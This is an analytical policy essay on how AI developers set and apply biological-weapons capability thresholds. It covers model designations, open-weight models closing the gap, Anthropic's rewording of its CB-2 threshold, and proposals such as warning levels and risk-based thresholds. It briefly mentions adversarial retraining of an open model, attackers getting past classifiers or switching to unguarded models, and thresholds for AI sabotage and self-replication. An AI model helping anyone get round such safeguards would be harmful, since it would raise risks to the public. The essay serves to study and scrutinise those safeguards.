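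OpenAI put its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b through a more demanding test by deliberately trying to make it dangerous. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so testing only the released version would not show what an attacker could get from it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes training the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High. This is good evidence that gpt-oss-120b is also below High, provided OpenAI was right about o3. By July, OpenAI was describing its earlier models as close to the threshold, so the margin may have been small.

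The researchers also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that it might add slightly to what those could already do in biology. The baseline for this comparison changes as new open models are released, while OpenAI's written threshold uses the tools available in 2021. OpenAI considered both comparisons when it decided to release the model.

Gemini 3 Pro is the hardest exception to reconcile with the prediction, because it was Google DeepMind's flagship. The company concluded in its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* that the model had not reached the novice threshold. It found that the model's information was accurate and sometimes usable, but generally not new, complete or detailed enough to significantly help attackers with low or medium resources. Three months earlier, the company could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the same threshold.

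Google DeepMind sharpened its framework in September 2025, between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, and it now relies on specific attack scenarios. General ability had not fallen between the two models. A company that judges complete scenarios can find that a model is excellent at science but still leaves too many gaps for a novice. OpenAI has no comparable way to reach that conclusion from its four tests, because they measure whether individual answers are right. Deep Think also uses much more computing per answer than Gemini 3 Pro, so the two models are not perfectly comparable.

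Amazon also cleared Nova Premier for release in 2025, although the model scored high on hazardous biology questions. Amazon sets a high threshold, which a model crosses only if its help would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Nova Premier was not among the strongest models of its time, so it is a weaker exception than Gemini 3 Pro.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have withdrawn a designation, although both have said that they might. Anthropic raised the possibility for Opus 4 if further tests went well. OpenAI wrote in July and again in September 2026 that laboratory studies with people might change its conclusion. Active Site's trial, the largest such study, had found no significant benefit from the models of mid-2025, but that result did not lead to a downgrade. Keeping the designations is defensible, since the trial was too small to exclude a large benefit.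 However, neither company has said how small the measured uplift would have to be, or how recent the model, for it to reverse a designation. By the time a trial ends, the company has also replaced the model that was tested, so it has little practical reason to relabel it.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

Few Chinese developers publish a biological threshold and a finding for each model, which is why none of their models appears in the table. Chinese evaluators have filled some of the gap. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which assessed a range of leading models against a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks a risk the laboratory considers intolerable. No model crossed a red line. For biology and chemistry, however, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the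 models were in the yellow zone, and said firmer claims would require more detailed threat modelling.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind were saying much the same thing at about the same time. Most of the models fell into this uncertain range, which suggests that the warning line was of little use for distinguishing between strong models.

Open-weight models have since stayed close to the leading closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December 2026. That puts it roughly level with the best public closed models of September, when OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra assessment.

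The calculation uses general benchmarks, and an open model could be further behind in biology, particularly if its developer removed hazardous text from the training data. But even a model a full year behind in biology would match the closed models of December 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already treating their flagship models as above the novice threshold. The available biology results are consistent with this. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, scored well above OpenAI's indicative threshold on text-only virology questions, although that threshold is for the full set, which includes images.

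A line drawn against the tools of 2021 will therefore almost certainly take in the best open models as well as the closed ones, if anyone applies it to them. How much this differs from a moving baseline is easy to work out under a simple assumption. Suppose that models have added the same amount of help, r, every month since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By December 2026, 48 months later, the best closed model provides:

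uplift over the old tools = 48r

uplift over the best open model = 3r

The first figure is 16 times the second, and the shorter the lag becomes, the further apart the two get.

The fixed line is also much harder for an open developer to accept. The standard safeguards are classifiers, which a user can leave out when running a downloaded model, and security against theft of the weights, which is pointless once the developer has published them. An open developer that accepted the line would have to withhold its model or remove the dangerous ability before release. Open developers therefore have a strong practical reason to compare their models with one another instead, as Reflection AI did.

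The short lag between closed and open models limits what closed developers' safeguards can achieve. If open models continue to follow three months behind in biology too, an attacker whom ChatGPT refuses can wait that long and download a similar model. A three-month delay may still be worthwhile for a major advance, but it is a much smaller benefit than a reader might infer from a statement that OpenAI has applied its High safeguards.

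### Models trained on proteins and genomes

The models compared so far are all general assistants. Specialised models such as AlphaFold 3 and ESM-2 are also very good at science, and may be better than any chatbot in a narrow area. But ESM-2 takes a sequence and returns numbers. It cannot answer a question such as why a cell culture died, and a novice who wanted to make a known weapon would get no plan, explanation or troubleshooting from it. Such a model is unlikely to meet a threshold for help to novices on its own, however much it improves.

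Specialised biological models may matter more for novel weapons, where biological design is one of the main obstacles. The developers' frameworks are a poor fit for these models because the thresholds apply to a company's own general-purpose models, and many specialised models come from universities and research institutes.

General assistants are also making specialised models easier to use. In SecureBio's test of rebuilding published biological AI tools, the version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reached 78 to 107 percent of the original tools' performance, depending on the task. SecureBio had already concluded from tests of GPT-5.6 that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. Those experts are not novices, but their case shows how the distinction could weaken. Once an assistant can run a protein model that otherwise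 requires a specialist, many more people can use it.

OpenAI also makes a model for life-science research that falls between the two types, described in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). OpenAI assessed the model on medicinal chemistry and genomics, ran the usual virology and troubleshooting tests and the four design tests, and gives users access according to how far it trusts them. A model of this kind can explain and troubleshoot as well as predict, so a novice could in principle benefit from it.

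Since August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have placed each of their leading general assistants above the novice threshold, and by mid-2026 OpenAI was doing the same with its cheapest. Not every capable science model has been placed above it, however. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, and so are specialised models. Whether a similar model from another company crosses still depends on that company's tests and on how it handles inconclusive results.

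### Who has ruled out the novel-weapons threshold

No developer in this record has announced that a model crossed the higher biological threshold. OpenAI has concluded for each of its 2026 flagships that it need not treat the model as Critical in biology. For GPT-5.6 in July, it relied on three tests, and the model scored below the cutoff on all of them. By September, OpenAI had decided to retire two of those tests because they were flawed. The July conclusion may still have been right, but it had less support than the three results suggested. GPT-6 Astra's results on four tests, three of them new, are better evidence.

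OpenAI also warns that all its tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. This strengthens the case for caution about the novice threshold, and it counts against OpenAI's use of low scores to argue that a model is safe enough under the novel-weapons threshold.

OpenAI has started to look at a wider range of skills. Turner quotes its descriptions of two exploratory tests for GPT-6.2. In one, the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In the other, it invents methods for predicting biological data, and OpenAI grades their novelty and accuracy separately. Such creative research could make a model more useful to a weapons team, but it is also close to what any biologist would want from one. If OpenAI later bases its Critical decisions on such tests, the Critical threshold could become as sensitive to general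 scientific progress as the lower one.

Anthropic has been more open about its doubts. It concluded that Mythos 5 met CB-1 but not CB-2, and according to gentic.news it added protections for both. In the August Risk Report, as Webull describes it, Anthropic did not go as far as saying that its models could replace the scarce experts the threshold concerns. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. In September it again concluded that its newest model, Mythos 5.1, could not replace those experts.

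Anthropic could rate the risk from a model as low and still think it fairly likely that the model was near CB-2, because the risk also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well the safeguards work. The company has published no probability that would let readers tell whether a low rating reflects confidence that the model lacks the ability or these other factors.

Gentic.news argues that the difficulty of measurement biases decisions about thresholds towards "not crossed", and that intermediate warning levels would correct this. The record supports that criticism better for novel weapons than for known ones. When Anthropic and OpenAI were uncertain about the novice threshold, which covers known weapons, they treated models as having crossed it. Both have acknowledged large gaps in their evidence about the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, but have left their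 models below it. One reason for the difference is that a Critical designation would oblige OpenAI to halt development until it had specified new safeguards, while the High safeguards were ready. That reason concerns the consequences of the designation rather than what the models can do. Anthropic has avoided some of the problem by adding protections for CB-2 even though it places its models below that threshold.

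Mowshowitz, an outside commentator, doubts that the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI's newest, deserve to be called Critical in biology, but is "not so confident that they don't". He would worry more if OpenAI did not already treat them as Critical for cybersecurity.

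## Whether the thresholds are meant to cover every capable model

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their thresholds as a way to pick out models that add to the risk of a catastrophe, and neither has said that it wants them to cover every capable model. But OpenAI expected ordinary progress to bring models to the novice threshold, and Anthropic wrote rules that made it hard for a strong scientific assistant to stay below it.

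### What the companies expected and what their rules do

In the introduction to its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it was "on the cusp of systems that can do new science" and act more independently, and that such systems would soon create a meaningful risk of severe harm. It did not mention any separate aptitude for weapons there. It also expected to reuse safeguards across releases, so most releases might need few new ones. This suggests that OpenAI expected many models to cross the threshold.

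OpenAI's framework aims for tests with "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous models that the tests catch. A developer content to treat every capable model as dangerous would need only recall, so the aim of high precision suggests that OpenAI did not want to flag them all.

Anthropic also worried about flagging too many models. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, explaining that they might miss new dangers but might also be "overly conservative relative to the actual threshold of concern". But its new rule required it to show that a model was sufficiently far below the thresholds, and this probably flagged more models than the tests had.

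Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, which announced the Opus 4 decision, describes the stronger safeguards as both an obligation and a choice. It restates the rule that can make them mandatory, then adds that Anthropic's policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". Both can be true, since Anthropic chose early to do what the rule might have required later. But the choice reflects Anthropic's view of one model, while the obligation would apply to every later model of similar ability until the tests improved.

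OpenAI therefore seems to have foreseen that its thresholds would cover a wide range of models, and Anthropic seems to have accepted that its own would too. The evidence that either company made this a goal is much weaker.

### Proving a crossing and ruling one out

To prove that a model meets a threshold, a developer needs evidence that the model's help is good enough at every stage where the user would otherwise fail, but finding one indispensable stage where the help falls short is enough to rule it out. Because these tasks are so different, there can be a long period when the developer can do neither.

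Suppose an attack has five such stages, and the developer is 80 percent confident, separately for each one, that the model's help is good enough. Its confidence in the whole chain is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

The developer thinks the model probably fails at some stage but cannot say which. If it wants to be 95 percent sure either way, it can rule the model out only when its confidence that the model would succeed at each of the five stages is below about 55 percent, and it can conclude that the model crosses the threshold only when that confidence is above about 99 percent. Between those values, the result is undecided. If a single general skill determines success at all five stages, the model passes all of them or none, and the undecided range widens to 5 to 95 percent.

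General progress can fairly quickly move a model into the range where it is uncertain whether the model crosses a threshold, because better explanation and troubleshooting help at several stages at once. Showing that a model is clearly above the threshold takes much stronger evidence. Until that evidence exists, the model's classification depends on the developer's default. Anthropic and OpenAI have treated uncertain models as above the novice threshold but below the novel-weapons threshold.

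The burden of a designation may explain some of that difference, but OpenAI has applied the cautious default at its highest level in cybersecurity despite the burden. It could not rule out Critical capabilities there, so it now treats its newest models as Critical. Its decision to leave the same models below Critical in biology may rest more on their low scores in the design tests than on reluctance to accept the consequences.

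A threshold is also easier to rule out if it requires success from beginning to end than if it requires only significant help with some part of the work, because a developer then needs to find only one stage the model can't complete.

### The case for a wide line

A threshold that covers only weapons-specific skill might miss much of what an attacker would use. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that the same underlying capabilities drive research and misuse, and its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* repeated the point a year later. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Someone reading only the early requests in such a project might struggle to tell whether the aim was a medicine or a poison. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to exploit this ambiguity by making dangerous tasks look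 like ordinary research.

OpenAI's threshold covers only the help a model adds beyond the tools available in 2021, so it excludes whatever textbooks and search engines already provided. This answers most of the possible objection that the argument would also apply to those tools, since they are dual-use too.

The costs of the two possible errors also favour a wide line. Let F be the cost of putting safeguards on a model that does not need them, M the cost of leaving a dangerous model without them, and p the chance that the model is dangerous. The expected cost of acting needlessly is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of failing to act is pM. A developer that wants to keep expected costs down should apply the safeguards when:

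p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever it puts the chance that a model is dangerous above 2 percent. It would then rightly put safeguards on many models that it thinks are almost certainly harmless. OpenAI reasons similarly but gives no figures. It says it is not acceptable to wait for a biological event before deciding how strong the safeguards should be, and concedes that its assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test.

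A false alarm does less harm when the safeguards are narrow. When Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections in 2025, it aimed to block long chains of help with making a weapon, beyond what was possible without language models, rather than single facts that anyone could look up. If the filter affects only a narrow set of conversations, most customers lose little when a company applies it to one more model.

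However, the safeguards have since become broader. *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI That Could Have Supported* (2026), an agency report in Deccan Chronicle, describes stronger safeguards in the company's latest models, which restrict biological research that could also be used for weapons. Anthropic concedes that, with Fable 5, much of the burden falls on legitimate scientists.

This weakens the argument from the consequences of error. If wider safeguards make a false alarm five times as harmful, the developer's threshold for acting rises from 2 percent to about 9 percent. If an attacker can get four-fifths of the same help from an unprotected rival, the benefit of acting, M, falls to a fifth, which on its own also raises the threshold from 2 percent to about 9 percent. A company that broadens its safeguards while open models catch up should therefore want stronger evidence before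 it designates a model, at least for the broadest restrictions.

### The case that a line every model crosses has failed

A label that applies to nearly every model gives little information about any one of them. In information theory, a yes-or-no label provides at most one bit of information on average, which happens when it splits the models evenly. If 98 percent of the models get the same label, it provides about 0.14 bits. A customer or regulator who hears that a new flagship model is above the novice threshold therefore learns almost nothing they could not have guessed.

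The loss is greater because Anthropic wanted its thresholds to inform people outside the company. When it explained its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic said it had hoped to persuade other companies and governments to act once a model reached a threshold. It would apply the safeguards to its own models and publish what it had learned about their abilities as evidence for wider measures. But its models approached the thresholds without clearly passing them, and Anthropic concluded that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

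Repeating the precaution does not obviously strengthen that case. If ten models in a row receive the safeguards and no attack follows, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards worked or were never needed. People may also start to take the label less seriously, so a company with proof that its eleventh model needs the safeguards would have to explain why this announcement was different.

Defenders can answer that a threshold is meant to trigger protections and doesn't have to distinguish between models, which other documents should do. Building codes similarly require smoke alarms in every house, including those unlikely to burn. NTI's *Risky Business* partly supports this view, since it praises OpenAI's detailed system card and outside testing for ChatGPT agent separately from the High designation.

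That answer is convincing for the safeguards the companies already have, but less so as a way to prepare for the next level. Suppose the chance that a novice could succeed with a model's help rises tenfold over three generations. All three models would have the same label, so the threshold would not show that safeguards designed for the first are too weak for the third. Someone would have to detect this by other means, and the 2026 policies rely more on such means.

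### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic admitted in February that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its rewritten policy promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections for models at the novice threshold, rather than trying to resolve the ambiguity with better definitions. These protections began as a precaution for one model whose capabilities were uncertain, and are now a standing minimum. Specific measures may change, but the protections as a whole must stay at least as robust.

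Anthropic had already done something similar for another threshold. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It did this because it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could automate some AI research, and because the assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. Anthropic could then meet the threshold's requirement without having to decide which models had crossed it.

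The rewrite also changes what Anthropic thinks developers should have to prove. Under the 2025 policy, the test was whether the model was far enough below a threshold. The 2026 policy recommends that developers of models at the novice threshold make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. A developer could make that argument about a very capable model with good safeguards. It would no longer need to show that the model was bad at biology, which general progress may have made impossible.

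Independent reactions were mixed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome the new Risk Reports but object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They stress that the company did not lower any existing protection, though it did weaken some future ones by dropping an implied promise to pause development and by turning a demanding security standard into a recommendation for the whole industry. The old policy started from strict requirements that Anthropic could relax if competitors did less, while the new one starts from milder requirements that Anthropic adds to if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

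Williams and Freund also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause. This helps explain why the novice threshold could cover many models while the novel-weapons threshold covered almost none. Declaring a model above the novice threshold required relatively little extra work, because Anthropic had already built the safeguards. The February rewrite weakened the incentive to avoid an honest declaration at the higher level, but a declaration now also obliges the company to do less.

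Little in the new policy would force a delay because of biology alone. Anthropic promises to hold back development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors, but this promise applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model could cross both biological thresholds without triggering that promise. The only promise about competitors that covers biology is to make a significant effort to match a rival's better protections when the cost is comparable, and Anthropic says it would not necessarily delay a release to do so.

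### How Anthropic reworded the novel-weapons threshold

On 26 May 2026, three months after the rewrite, Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2. The table compares the April policy's wording, which was the same as February's, with the July version, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December.

| Element | February to May 2026 | Current wording |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of help | "Significantly help" people make or obtain weapons and deploy them | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons |
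| People helped | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes |
| What the help makes possible | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | The whole path from designing an agent to deploying it, which would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist |
| Number of such specialists | Not stated | Small, for example hundreds |
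| Severity | Damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse |
| Baseline | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic's new definition requires a more demanding kind of help than the old one, but sets a lower minimum for harm. A model that halves the time a weapons team spends on reading and analysis, but leaves the team just as dependent on a leading specialist, could have met the old definition if the team were working on something far worse than COVID-19. It would not meet the new one. A model that replaces the specialist for an agent about as dangerous as COVID-19 meets the new definition, but would have fallen short of the old one on severity.

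The kind of help matters more to the question of general progress. Almost any excellent research assistant can significantly help a team of experts, so a model could come closer to meeting the old definition just by getting better at science. Under the new definition, it has to provide something the team cannot otherwise get. The footnote on recent PhDs reinforces this, because a team with that training already has plenty of ordinary competence.

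A model could still eventually meet the new definition through general scientific progress. The scarce expertise is scientific, so a model that matched the best specialists throughout biology might supply most of it without special training in weapons. The definition also covers formulation and dissemination, which are less common in academic biology, although drug developers do related work. A model might therefore need some weapons-specific ability to help with those stages, unless the team could manage them alone.

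Anthropic's stated reason for the change was to "better track the threat model of concern". It gave a longer defense in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, quoted in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. In the system card, Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification of what it had always meant, and says its earlier arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also work for the new one. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' policies, points out that this judgment is Anthropic's alone and that the company is reusing its old arguments without repeating the analyses.

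Anthropic had good grounds to rewrite the text. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company acknowledged in April that many existing models met the old wording if it was taken literally. Changing the text to match the danger Anthropic was worried about seems better than continuing to ignore the old wording or applying it to all those models, which would have made the higher threshold as uninformative as the lower one.

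Critics still have a fair point about the timing. On a literal reading of the old text, many models had crossed the threshold, and after the change Anthropic says none has. If the new text only clarifies the old intent, then between February and May the company was making decisions by a standard it had not published. Outsiders who checked a model against the policy would have reached a different conclusion from Anthropic, with no way to know why.

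Nor was CB-2 the first line that Anthropic moved. The changelog in Anthropic's July policy records several earlier and later cases:

- In October 2024, it turned a threshold for models that could copy and sustain themselves into a checkpoint that only prompts more testing, because it no longer thought that ability called for the stronger standard.
- In May 2025, the month it released Opus 4, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to allow than a theft.
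- In July 2026, it specified that its threshold for automated AI research would not count as crossed if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if AI tools were making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be.

Each change has a plausible explanation, and Anthropic has also added thresholds, including one in March 2025 for models that could help state weapons programmes. The pattern is worrying mainly because the same company sets the threshold, tests the model against it and decides whether it was set correctly. A company usually discovers that a threshold is badly worded when a model gets close to it, so honest corrections tend to come at the same time as self-serving ones.

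Anthropic probably had less reason in May to avoid finding that a model had crossed CB-2 than it would have had a year earlier. Under the February policy, a crossing commits the company to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to a wider range of uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers. It has already added protections for CB-2, even though it places its models below that threshold. But after a crossing it would also have to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it met the recommended standard for the industry, which probably includes security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model. Admitting that it fell short would be embarrassing, even though the policy would not require it to stop.

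Anthropic appears to have improved the wording of CB-2 through a weak procedure. It did not hide the change, since its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the updated threshold. It could also assess the next model under both the old and new definitions and publish the two results. Matching results would support its claim to have clarified the threshold, while differing results would show readers which words had made the difference.

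### When rivals release similar models

OpenAI has a way to relax its response to a designation without moving the threshold. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that field. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
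- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The last condition is probably the weakest. A downloadable model may have no working safeguards at all, so OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk therefore has to provide most of the protection, but it depends on the same reasoning that makes a moving baseline attractive, which is that one more source may add little if attackers can already get the help elsewhere. The public acknowledgement would at least let others challenge that judgment.

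In routine decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' models that have crossed the threshold and how well those companies protect them. The group could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards without using the exception. In either case the model would still be classified as High, so the threshold could continue to cover many models while the safeguards on them became weaker.

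Anthropic's current policy allows a similar argument. If the company decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models already create much of the risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both explicitly approve the decision. The company also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own models add little to them.

### Other ways to draw the line

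Developers could add warning levels below a threshold, each tied to a bottleneck that stops attackers today. Gentic.news recommends similar intermediate levels. A developer might commit in advance to act if novices using the model finish a harmless laboratory stage in half the usual time, or need far fewer corrections from an expert. Partial evidence would then count in favour of stronger safeguards. At present, a company can accept that a model helps a great deal with one stage and still conclude, correctly, that the model has not been shown to help with the whole attack.

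General progress alone could easily trigger a warning level for troubleshooting, probably before it carried a model over the main threshold. The Shanghai laboratory's yellow line had this problem in 2025, when the laboratory could not clear most of the models it tested. Separate warning levels for each bottleneck would be more informative. For example, GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at getting orders past DNA screening, but it was better at rebuilding biological AI tools, so it might have triggered a warning level for computational biology without triggering one for screening. It is hard to decide which bottleneck matters most, because easing one achieves little if another still stops the attacker.

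Developers could also agree on a test that would convince sceptics. The most persuasive would be a trial in which non-experts, half of them with a model to help, tried to produce a harmless virus from start to finish. They would find and adapt their own procedures, buy their own equipment and learn the practical skills in a basic but secure laboratory, whereas Active Site's participants started with a well-equipped laboratory and the necessary materials. Developers would have to agree beforehand on what result would count, because people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether a 5 percent success rate is alarming.

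Such a trial would be expensive. To detect a rise in success from 5 to 15 percent reliably, researchers would need about 140 people in each group by the usual formula, nearly twice as many as Active Site had. If each participant had a budget of $50,000, the budgets alone would total $14 million. General progress could still produce a positive result, but only if it helped more novices finish, and a novice threshold ought to catch that kind of progress. If both groups did well, researchers would have found a serious danger that safeguards on AI models could do little to reduce.

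A moving baseline would be the most effective way to stop shared progress from pushing every model past the threshold. Only a model well ahead of its rivals would cross, so the label would be informative again, but it would reflect a company's lead rather than the total help available to an attacker. Companies could avoid choosing between baselines by publishing uplift against both, but they would still need to decide which figure triggers the safeguards.

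Finally, a company could set its threshold on estimated risk. In simplified form, the expected number of extra deaths per year is:

R = A × b × u × D

Here A is the number of people who would attempt an attack with the model each year, b is the share of them who get past the safeguards, u is the uplift in their chance of success, and D is the number of deaths a successful attack would cause. With invented figures of 10 people, 20 percent, 1 percentage point and 10,000 deaths, their product R is 200 expected extra deaths a year. If a better model doubles the uplift, R rises to 400, so general progress alone could cross a threshold of 300. If better classifiers also halve the share who get through, R returns to 200, and the more capable model stays below the threshold.

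A model can also cross a risk threshold without changing, because safeguards sometimes fail. The Next Web reports that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict on risk in the same August report that disclosed the gap in its biological classifiers. A gap like that would not take a model over a capability threshold, because the models were just as capable with the classifiers off.

A risk threshold is hard to apply because nobody knows A, and the other terms are not much easier to estimate. A company could reach almost any value of R by choosing optimistic figures, which outsiders would find harder to challenge than a test score. A risk threshold also cannot tell a developer when to start building safeguards, because the estimate assumes they already exist. OpenAI's framework avoids this problem by using capability to decide when safeguards are necessary and the remaining risk to decide whether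 the company can release the model. A wide capability threshold then does less harm, because crossing it commits the company to preparing safeguards and making a case about the remaining risk, where it can still distinguish between models that have all crossed the threshold.
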